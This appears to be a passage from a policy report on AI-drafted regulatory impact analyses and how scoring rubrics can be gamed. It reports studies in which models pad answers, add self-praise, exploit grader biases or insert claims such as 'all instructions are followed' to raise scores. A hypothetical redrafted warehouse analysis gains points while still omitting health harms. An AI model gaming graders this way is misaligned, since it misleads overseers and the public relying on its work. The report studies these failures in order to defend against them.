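| | Weak grader: medicine / science | Strong grader: medicine / science |
|---|---|---|
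| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% / 76% | 92% / 92% |
| Criteria credited wrongly before training | 10% / 20% | 5% / 6% |
| Share of new credit that the whole panel rejected | Rose from 39% to 65% / rose from 63% to 75% | 15–21% / 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Before training, the weak grader wrongly credited one medical criterion in ten. By the end, about two thirds of the criteria it had started to mark as met since the previous check, 25 steps earlier, were wrongly credited. The two rates have different denominators, but the increase shows that the model was learning more and more from the grader's mistakes. Larger versions of the model, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar increase.

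The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Some answers met only part of a criterion, some only implied what the criterion required them to state, and others covered the right topic without making the specific claim. Any of these errors could raise an RIA's score. For example, a lenient grader might accept a paragraph that only discussed air quality when the criterion required an estimate of harm to health and the evidence behind it.

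### A better score for a worse answer

The strong grader made far fewer errors, but the answers still got worse in important ways. When the panel compared the medical answers using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubrics show what had changed:

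| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that what the rubrics rewarded was the cause. Presence criteria, which require an answer to contain something, such as at least three symptoms of a disease, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require an answer to be free of something, such as medically incorrect statements, carried 8.6%, and the rest was unclassified. People who can list the facts a good answer should include still cannot list every way an answer might mislead.

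Training under those incentives raised the share of presence criteria the model met, by weight, from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The model met 60% of the criteria for safety disclaimers, up from 26%. Its answers almost tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They contained more claims and therefore more false ones, although meeting more presence criteria was not associated with a higher proportion of false claims.

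These results are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues carried out each training run only once. In the comparison without rubrics, the judges still had instructions to rate conciseness and count false claims. Judges with a vaguer prompt might have minded the extra length less.

A controlled experiment provides stronger evidence of the cause. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked a request. A program could identify exactly which facts determined each decision, so the researchers knew the true quality of every explanation. When the reward counted relevant facts and penalised irrelevant ones, true quality rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 (maximum 1).

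They then used a grader that checked only whether the cited facts were enough to justify the decision. It did not penalise irrelevant facts, so the model learned to add them. In one late example, the model cited eight facts when only three mattered. The grader's score reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667. Another grader without this penalty had a similar effect.

In all ten repeat runs on other set-ups, the model trained with this grader ended with lower true quality than one trained on the exact reward. The shortfall was statistically clear in seven of them, but much smaller than in the original runs. The explanations did not increase in word count, so a word limit would not have stopped the padding.

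### How soon a model finds a weakness

An agency would probably not know its grader's weaknesses in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds known weaknesses to the grading to find out how quickly a model discovers them. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks and health questions. An ordinary AI grader scored each answer, and the researchers added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could tell when the model had begun to exploit the bonus.

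| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction-following: training step when exploitation began | Health: training step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases | Never | 68 |
| A particular format | 301 | Never |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

The model exploited the bias in six of the eight settings, and might have done so in the other two with longer training. It exploited a bias sooner when the feature the bias rewarded already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this tendency with an odds ratio, which divides the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. The ratio was 1.02 for blessing phrases in health answers, which the model exploited first, and 0.53 for self-praise in instruction-following, which it exploited last.

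The model usually exploited a bias quickly once it had found one. The exception was the format bias, probably because the format was hard to produce. Even when prompted to use the format, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

If the same pattern holds for RIAs, a model would learn early to exploit a grader's preference for length, because thorough RIAs tend to be long. It might take longer to learn that a grader rewards claims of rigour, since good analysts don't especially tend to make them. The weaknesses a model finds first would then be the hardest to notice, because exploiting them produces drafts that look like good work.

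### Presence criteria in the Report Card

These experiments covered medicine, science, instruction-following, essays and access decisions, often with small models. None involved RIAs, so any conclusion about RIAs is an inference. The inference is strongest where a scorecard is structured like the rubrics in the experiments, and the Report Card is even more one-sided than Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics.

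Under all six of its criteria, an RIA earns points mainly by containing something, such as evidence of a problem or a comparison of net benefits. It earns no points for leaving out false claims, irrelevant material or alternatives chosen to make the preferred option look good.

The Report Card does rate how well an RIA handles each of these things, so a grader who notices that the evidence for a problem is false can give a low score. The criteria therefore contain some implicit absence tests, but no question prompts the grader to look for the fault. Padding is even safer for the drafter, because graders have no instruction to deduct points when three good pages of analysis sit among 30 irrelevant ones. The original 12-criterion version did at least assess whether the text was clear.

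Yes/no checklists are easier to game because a single sentence can meet a criterion. A drafter could still pass Britain's pass-or-fail test by adding text to each of the three parts that count towards the result.

### The warehouse RIA, redrafted

Suppose the warehouse agency asks its model to revise the RIA until the score stops rising. The model has the six criteria and the graders' notes, but no new data on health. After several rounds, the graders give these scores:

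| Criterion | Before | After | What the model added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 2 | 4 | A theory that the monitoring rule was designed for larger sites, with figures on costs at small ones |
| Alternatives | 2 | 4 | Eight more monitoring schedules, each with estimated savings |
| Benefits | 3 | 4 | A range for owners' savings and a test of the main assumptions |
| Costs | 2 | 3 | Sections on prices, uncertainty and who bears the administrative costs |
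| Use of the analysis | 2 | 4 | A detailed account of how the estimated savings led to the chosen schedule |
| Net benefits | 3 | 4 | A table ranking every option by net benefits |
| Total | 14 | 23 | |

The rule has not changed, and the RIA still leaves out the $120 million a year in harm to residents' health. Its ten alternatives to the chosen schedule do not include the better option of keeping the current monitoring near homes.

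The costs score, an average across five aspects, rises from 2 to 3 although the largest cost is missing. The graders had given the aspects 4, 2, 0, 2 and 2, and now give them 4, 4, 0, 4 and 3. The 0 is for changes in behaviour, the aspect that covers the extra emissions. An RIA with 0 for that aspect and full marks on everything else would get 4 for costs and 29 out of 30 overall, while still omitting the harm to residents.

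The redraft scores 15 out of 20 on the four analysis criteria, higher than the averages for the Energy Department's efficiency standards (12.9) and for national air quality standards (13.5), which were among the best-analysed rules in the Report Card. Yet it required no new research on the health effects, the question that matters most. A first-rate study of those effects would have added only one point to the original total, whereas the new text added nine.

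The additions may all be accurate, including the theory about small sites and the range for owners' savings. A grader could check every sentence, find no error, and still not realise that the RIA overstates net benefits fivefold.

### Changing the rule to suit the score

A model that drafts both the rule and the RIA can raise the score by changing the RIA or by choosing a rule that is easier to analyse. The experiments have no real equivalent to the second method, because a medical answer or an essay is the whole product, whereas an RIA describes a separate rule.

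Suppose the agency is considering two requirements for warehouses, each costing owners $10 million a year. Efficient lighting would save $25 million of electricity, which the model can calculate from bills. Air filters would prevent $60 million of harm to health, but nobody has studied filters at warehouses, so the RIA could include only a rough estimate. The lighting rule would probably get the higher score for benefits and net benefits, even though its actual net benefits are $15 million and the filter rule's are $50 million.

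If the agency chooses the lighting rule because of the score, its RIA can be accurate, complete and well written, and deserve its high score. The public still loses $35 million a year compared with the filter rule. Someone has to ask why the agency did not propose the filter rule, because finding fault with the RIA would not help.

Agencies that rely on monetised effects already have a reason to prefer measures with easily priced benefits, and scoring drafts could strengthen that preference. A model could test hundreds of versions of a rule and drop each provision that lowered the score, including protections for privacy or dignity that have no agreed price. If an agency also used scores to decide which subjects to regulate, it might favour areas with plenty of data and neglect those where nobody has done the research.

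Changing the rule can also be the best result of optimisation. If the search for a higher score led the model to compare more locations, it might find the option of keeping monitoring near homes. The agency would then have a better rule as well as a better score. Report Card scores do not measure a rule's merits, so they cannot distinguish this outcome from choosing the lighting rule.

### The improvement is partly real

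Most of these methods also produced real gains. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts raises expected quality by 0.88 standard deviations, even with a mediocre grader. Arunkumar and colleagues' model improved substantially when the reward was exact, and it also improved with some flawed graders. One of these used outdated access rules, but the model still improved because the grader put most explanations in the right order.

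Grading can also stop a draft from getting worse. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model that kept revising its answers without a judge made them longer, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. When the system kept only revisions that a judge preferred, the answers improved consistently.

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model did better on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.316 with the strong grader. With the weak grader, it peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, still above its starting score. Wang and colleagues also found mixed results. Training without a planted bias raised the health score from 42.8 to 47.4. Two of the three models that exploited a bias still finished slightly above the original, at 43.2 and 44.4, but the third, which learned to praise itself, fell to 36.1.

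These gains are a good reason to expect optimisation to improve a careless AI draft. If an RIA has no baseline or gives no range for its estimates, a model can add what is missing, and the revised RIA will be more useful. Even an imperfect grader can help if it can recognise a missing baseline.

The size of the improvement depends on the measure, though. HealthBench is itself a rubric, with 76% of its weight on presence criteria. The trained model had the higher HealthBench score, but when the panel compared answers to HealthBench questions without the criteria, it preferred the original medical model in 57% of the cases with a clear preference.

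Gains on some criteria also cannot make up for a decisive omission. The redrafted warehouse RIA now gives a range for owners' savings, explains the problem more fully and more clearly compares the options it considers. But a minister who reads it will be just as wrong about the rule's net benefits as before, and will have more reason to trust the figure.

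## Checks that make a scorecard harder to game

The redrafted warehouse RIA gained nine points without any new research on residents' health. To prevent that, an overseer could change the criteria, how graders apply them, or the steps an agency must take before and after grading. Nobody appears to have tested changes to criteria or grading on RIAs, so the evidence on those changes comes mostly from rubrics for AI answers. The evidence on agency procedures comes from RIAs that people wrote.

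### Criteria for what a draft must not contain

Absence criteria check for false claims, padding and unsupported conclusions, which most scorecards do not cover. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows why scorecards need these criteria. It uses questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. One asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. A rubric written by a Claude model gave full credit on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials meant no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36. Accepting "no study has found harm" as an estimate of zero harm in the warehouse RIA would be the same mistake.

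On the 45 hardest questions, attacks of this kind beat 36% to 98% of the AI-written rubrics, depending on which model had written them. No attack succeeded when the rubric listed the claims that the evidence could not support and gave zero to any answer that made one. This is partly a result of the test's design, because the same list decided which answers counted as dishonest. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped less. In the three models given this instruction, the success rate of attacks fell from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36%, and from 67% to 49%. A general ban on unsupported claims is therefore weak protection, and someone who knows the evidence has to list the claims that a particular RIA must not make.

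Absence criteria can also block known tricks. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes a model that learned during training to add lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the grader. Adding two criteria, one against self-evaluation and one against answers that broke off mid-sentence, stopped this behaviour. An RIA scorecard could deduct points for claims of rigour and for pages irrelevant to the decision, but somebody has to notice a trick before a criterion can be written against it.

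### Failures that other points cannot offset

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests testing any rubric by choosing an essential requirement and calculating how much of the score an answer keeps if it fails only that requirement. On the Report Card, an RIA that ignores the harm caused by changes in behaviour can still score 29 out of 30.

A veto stops other points from making up for such a failure. *CARE* (2026) reduces the total score to zero if an answer breaks any anti-gaming criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also gives zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. With a veto requiring a monetary estimate or a break-even figure for every important effect, the redrafted warehouse RIA would fall from 23 points to 0.

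There is some evidence that strict scoring trains models better. In *AdvancedIF*, a model rewarded only when it met every criterion scored 58.1 on an instruction-following test, compared with 53.6 for a model given partial credit. However, the test counted only answers that met every criterion, which favoured the strictly trained model, and the partial-credit model still did better in one of the three categories.

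Vetoes also make a grader's errors more serious. If a scorecard has five vetoes and the grader wrongly applies each to 5% of sound drafts, about 23% of sound drafts will fail. A vetoed draft should therefore go to a person who can overrule the veto. Each veto should also depend on something the grader can verify, since a drafter can get past a vague one by adding text, as with Britain's pass-or-fail tests.

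### A table of who gains and who pays

A required table would make it harder to overlook an affected group. It would have a row for each group, such as owners, workers, customers, nearby residents and the government, and columns for gains, losses and the net result. Software could check that the rows add up to the RIA's totals. With this table, the first warehouse RIA would have had either a blank in the residents' row or a number that somebody had to justify.

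The overseer should choose which groups get their own rows in the table before drafting begins, because a drafter could otherwise merge the residents into "the public". The table should also break down the results by income, but it doesn't need income weights. No study appears to have tested whether such a table improves RIAs. Many agencies would struggle to fill it in, because agencies have rarely calculated net benefits for any group.

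### Attacking the scorecard before using it

An agency could look for gaps in its scorecard by trying to write a bad RIA that gets full marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated this approach for rubrics. Their system, RubricArmor, works in rounds:

1. An AI attacker writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion while doing the task badly.
2. A grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate model checks that it has a serious defect.
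3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The system keeps the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, the original rubric gave full marks to an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia.

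The researchers tested whether each rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. RubricArmor's rubrics did so 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. The rubrics barely grew in length, so the gain did not come from adding more criteria. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three small models on the rubrics, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

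The method needs many model calls for each rubric, and if the model that confirms defects makes a mistake, it can add a bad criterion. The method also cannot repair a gap that this model fails to detect. For example, if the model did not identify that looser monitoring could harm residents, it would find no defect in the warehouse RIA.

### Recalculating figures and tracing citations

Software can recalculate an RIA's figures if the agency submits the spreadsheet behind them. This would catch arithmetic errors, tables that disagree with each other, and numbers that a model wrote without calculating them. It would not flag any error in the warehouse RIA, because $150 million is the correct total for the effects it includes.

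Citations need two checks. Software can check whether each source exists, which would probably have exposed the fabricated references in the health department's grant notice. A person, or a model whose work a person spot-checks, then has to read the source and decide whether it supports the claim.

A reviewer who checks only a sample of references could easily miss a bad one. It makes more sense for software to look up every source and for people to concentrate on the sources behind the figures that decide the result.

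### Graders from different developers

Using graders from several model families protects against the weaknesses of any one model. Qin and colleagues gave three models the same 45 answers and asked which ones made claims that the evidence did not support. The share of attacks counted as successful was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. Gemini and GPT flagged every attack that Claude flagged, but some of their additional flags may have been false alarms.

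Using several graders offers protection to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three graders each miss a certain kind of omission 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time, but if they tend to miss it in the same drafts, that figure could be as high as 20%. Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of shared weaknesses. Their weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly identical. An agency should therefore investigate when graders disagree, but not treat agreement as proof that a draft is sound.

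A second grader can also show when to stop optimising. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions using a cheap grader and checked it every 20 steps with a stronger grader that cost about 20 times as much. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap grader's score kept rising to 72%. An agency that sees its second grader's score fall while the first keeps rising should go back to an earlier draft.

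Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar warning sign that doesn't require another grader. They measured how much the model's answers changed when it was given the rubric. That difference stopped shrinking at about the time true quality stopped improving. Measuring it requires access to the model's word probabilities.

### Criteria the drafter cannot see

A drafter cannot tailor text to a criterion it does not know about. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested a temporary version of this idea, called Rubric Dropout. At each training step, they left a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward, so no shortcut earned points every time. They still tested the model on the full rubric.

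For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, dropping half the criteria raised the average score the stronger grader gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. Rubric Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria were dropped. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, apparently because too little of the rubric remained. Almost every result comes from a single training run.

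Hiding one criterion does little if another rewards the same text. If a rubric states a requirement in three ways and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout drops similar criteria as a group, which raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. On the Report Card, the criteria for using the analysis and for explaining the choice in terms of net benefits would probably belong in one group.

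The Report Card is poorly suited to random dropout because it has only six criteria, while the rubrics in the experiment averaged nearly 30. Dropout also doesn't add criteria that are missing from the scorecard. An agency could instead publish the general scorecard and withhold a few questions about the specific rule, such as whether the RIA estimates how much emissions would rise. It could publish those questions with the results so that outsiders could still check the grading.

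Specific questions are especially worth hiding because an attacker can use them as a guide. Qin and colleagues found that seven of the 11 models wrote rubrics at least as easy to exploit as a crude generic one that only rewarded decisive answers. They suspect that the attacker learned what to claim from the detailed criteria. The four best models' rubrics were harder to exploit than the generic one, so detail is not always a weakness.

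### A comparison without the scorecard

A reviewer who hasn't seen the criteria or the scores should also compare the original and optimised drafts. This can reveal whether the scorecard rewards the wrong things, even when graders apply it correctly. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main training runs, judges without the rubric tended to prefer the original model. On a seven-point scale, the judges' overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weaker grader, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with the stronger one.

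This check can fail because all the drafts may share the same fault. Qin and colleagues had a model write five ordinary answers to each of 18 questions. Choosing with the rubric yielded an honest answer whenever there was one. But for five questions, every answer made unsupported claims, so no method of choosing among them could have worked. Both versions of the warehouse RIA omit the harm to residents, and a reader comparing them might well prefer the more polished one. So the comparison should include a short estimate by an economist who has not read either draft.

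### Procedures that bring in outside information

Agencies can also learn what is missing from people outside the drafting team. Ellig and Fike examined which procedures went with better RIAs for 71 American rules proposed between 2008 and 2010. They used eight criteria from the original Report Card, worth 40 points, on which the average score was 24. After controlling for factors such as the agency and the size of the rule, their main estimates were:

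| Procedure | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Earlier public notice or request for information | 3.7 to 4.2 points higher |
| Consultation with state, local or tribal governments | 3.8 to 3.9 points higher |
| White House review of average length (62 days) | 3.4 to 4.0 points higher |
| Advisory committee | 1.1 to 1.6 points higher, but not clearly different from zero |
| Public meeting before the proposal | 4.2 to 4.8 points lower |

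RIAs also scored nearly three points lower when OIRA had an acting head instead of a presidential appointee. The link between RIA scores and longer review is hard to interpret, because a more thorough RIA may take longer to read. To explain the finding on public meetings, Ellig and Fike suggest that interest groups may strike a deal that makes the analysis less relevant, or that agencies may write down less of what everyone has already discussed.

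These results show which procedures are associated with higher scores, but a model can raise a score without any of them. The case studies are more persuasive because they show what agencies learned. When the Department of Energy published a preliminary analysis of efficiency standards for refrigerators, manufacturers pointed out that efficient refrigerators have more parts that need repair. The department had left out those repair costs, so it added them. It also replaced survey-based estimates of electricity use with meter readings. According to Ellig and Fike's summary of the study, White House review led the Food and Drug Administration to acknowledge that graphic warnings on cigarette packets might have no benefit.

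Of the procedures before the proposal, only consultation with state governments had a statistically significant link with the score for alternatives. State and local officials would probably also know which warehouses are near homes, so they could suggest keeping the monitoring there. But consultation takes time. The Department of Energy allows 75 days for comments on its preliminary analyses, while the Department of Transportation wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days.

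Public comment on the proposal itself gives outsiders another chance to find an omission, if somebody reads the comments. Evaluation after the rule takes effect can reveal errors that nobody could have found in the document, and the OECD recommends treating it as a complement to the RIA. The agency has to plan this evaluation early. More than 3,000 of the 400,000 residents near the warehouses would die in an ordinary year, so death records could not reveal nine extra deaths. Monitors could show whether emissions had risen as forecast, but the warehouse rule cuts back on monitoring, so the agency would need to keep full monitoring at a sample of sites.

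### How much AI text people can check

Most of these checks need people at some point. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (April 2026), Jordan Ascher, policy counsel at Governing for Impact, argued that people's capacity to review AI output should limit how much of it an agency uses. He compares a language model to a diligent junior employee whose work a manager must always check. If a full check takes 300 hours and an agency's reviewers have 1,200 hours a month, the agency can check four drafts a month, even if a model can write three an hour.

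Ascher also argues that agencies should not use a model for work that takes about as much effort to check as to do. A lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court case, but would struggle to confirm that it is consistent with every relevant precedent. Similarly, an economist can check a calculation of owners' savings much more easily than a claim that the RIA has left out no important effect.

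Ascher also recommends asking a model the same question more than once, since differences between its answers can reveal uncertainty. He says reviewers should see the prompts, because asking a model to argue for a rule will produce a one-sided analysis, and senior staff should review work that directly affects the content of a regulation. He accepts that officials may still approve drafts without reading them properly, especially under pressure.

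Germany's statistical office is developing a system in which AI will estimate compliance costs only when it predicts they will be low, and people will estimate the rest. The OECD reports unresolved problems with data quality, the difficulty of German legal language and explaining the system's predictions.

Dividing the work this way makes good use of scarce experts, but if the system's initial prediction mistakes a high cost for a low one, no person will estimate that cost. The office could have people estimate a random sample of the supposedly low costs to find out how often this happens. Sorting by compliance cost would also be wrong for the warehouse rule, because its main danger is harm to people who do not have to comply with it.

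### A procedure for one AI-drafted rule

An agency could combine the checks in the following order:

| Step | Who does it | What stops the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish the problem, baseline and first options, and consult state and local officials | Programme staff and an economist | No evidence of a problem that the rule could fix |
| 2. List the essential effects and affected groups, and write the hidden questions | An economist outside the drafting team | An incomplete list, which prevents drafting from starting |
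| 3. Draft the rule and RIA, keeping the prompts and calculations | Drafting staff, using a model | Missing prompts or calculations |
| 4. Recalculate every figure and look up every source | Software, with an analyst to resolve errors | A figure that nobody can reproduce or a source that does not exist |
| 5. Compare the legal text with the RIA, and read the sources for the decisive figures | A lawyer and a subject specialist | A mismatch between the rule and the RIA, or a source that does not support its claim |
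| 6. Apply the essential criteria and hidden questions | Models from three developers | Any failure that the economist from step 2 confirms |
| 7. Compare the options without the scorecard | A second economist, who has not seen the scores | A better option that the agency has no good reason to reject |
| 8. Review the whole record | A senior official, then OIRA | Refusal by the official or return by OIRA |
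| 9. Publish the proposal and respond to comments | Agency staff | A newly discovered effect that could change the decision |
| 10. Measure the results on a fixed date | A named official outside the programme | Harm above the break-even point, which reopens the rule |

Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole. For the warehouse rule, at step 1 local officials might propose keeping the monitoring near homes, and at step 2 the economist should list residents' health as an essential effect. If the RIA still omitted that effect, the draft would fail at step 6 no matter how many points it had earned elsewhere. But if both the officials and the economist overlooked the residents, the draft could reach public comment before anyone noticed.

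### What the checks cost

Full checking could use up much of the time that AI saves. Suppose people need 500 hours to write an RIA and 100 hours to check it, and a model reduces the writing to 10 hours. If checking still takes 100 hours, the total falls from 600 hours to 110, a saving of 82%. The saving drops to 48% if the AI draft takes 300 hours to check, and to 15% if it takes 500. The waiting time for consultation and public comment is the same in every case.

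An agency can save specialist time by running the quickest checks first. If each specialist review takes 100 hours and software rejects 40% of drafts beforehand, the agency saves an average of 40 specialist hours per draft. It could also reserve the full procedure for rules with large or uncertain effects, including harm to people outside the regulated industry. But it should not skip the slow checks merely because a draft scored well, since a draft optimised for the scorecard is likely to score well too.

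For some parts of an RIA, checking a model's draft may take as long as writing that part without it. To verify a model's estimate of harm to the warehouse residents, a specialist might have to find the emissions data, choose the health studies and redo the calculation. The agency would do better to have the specialist write that estimate and have the model estimate the owners' savings, which software can check against invoices.
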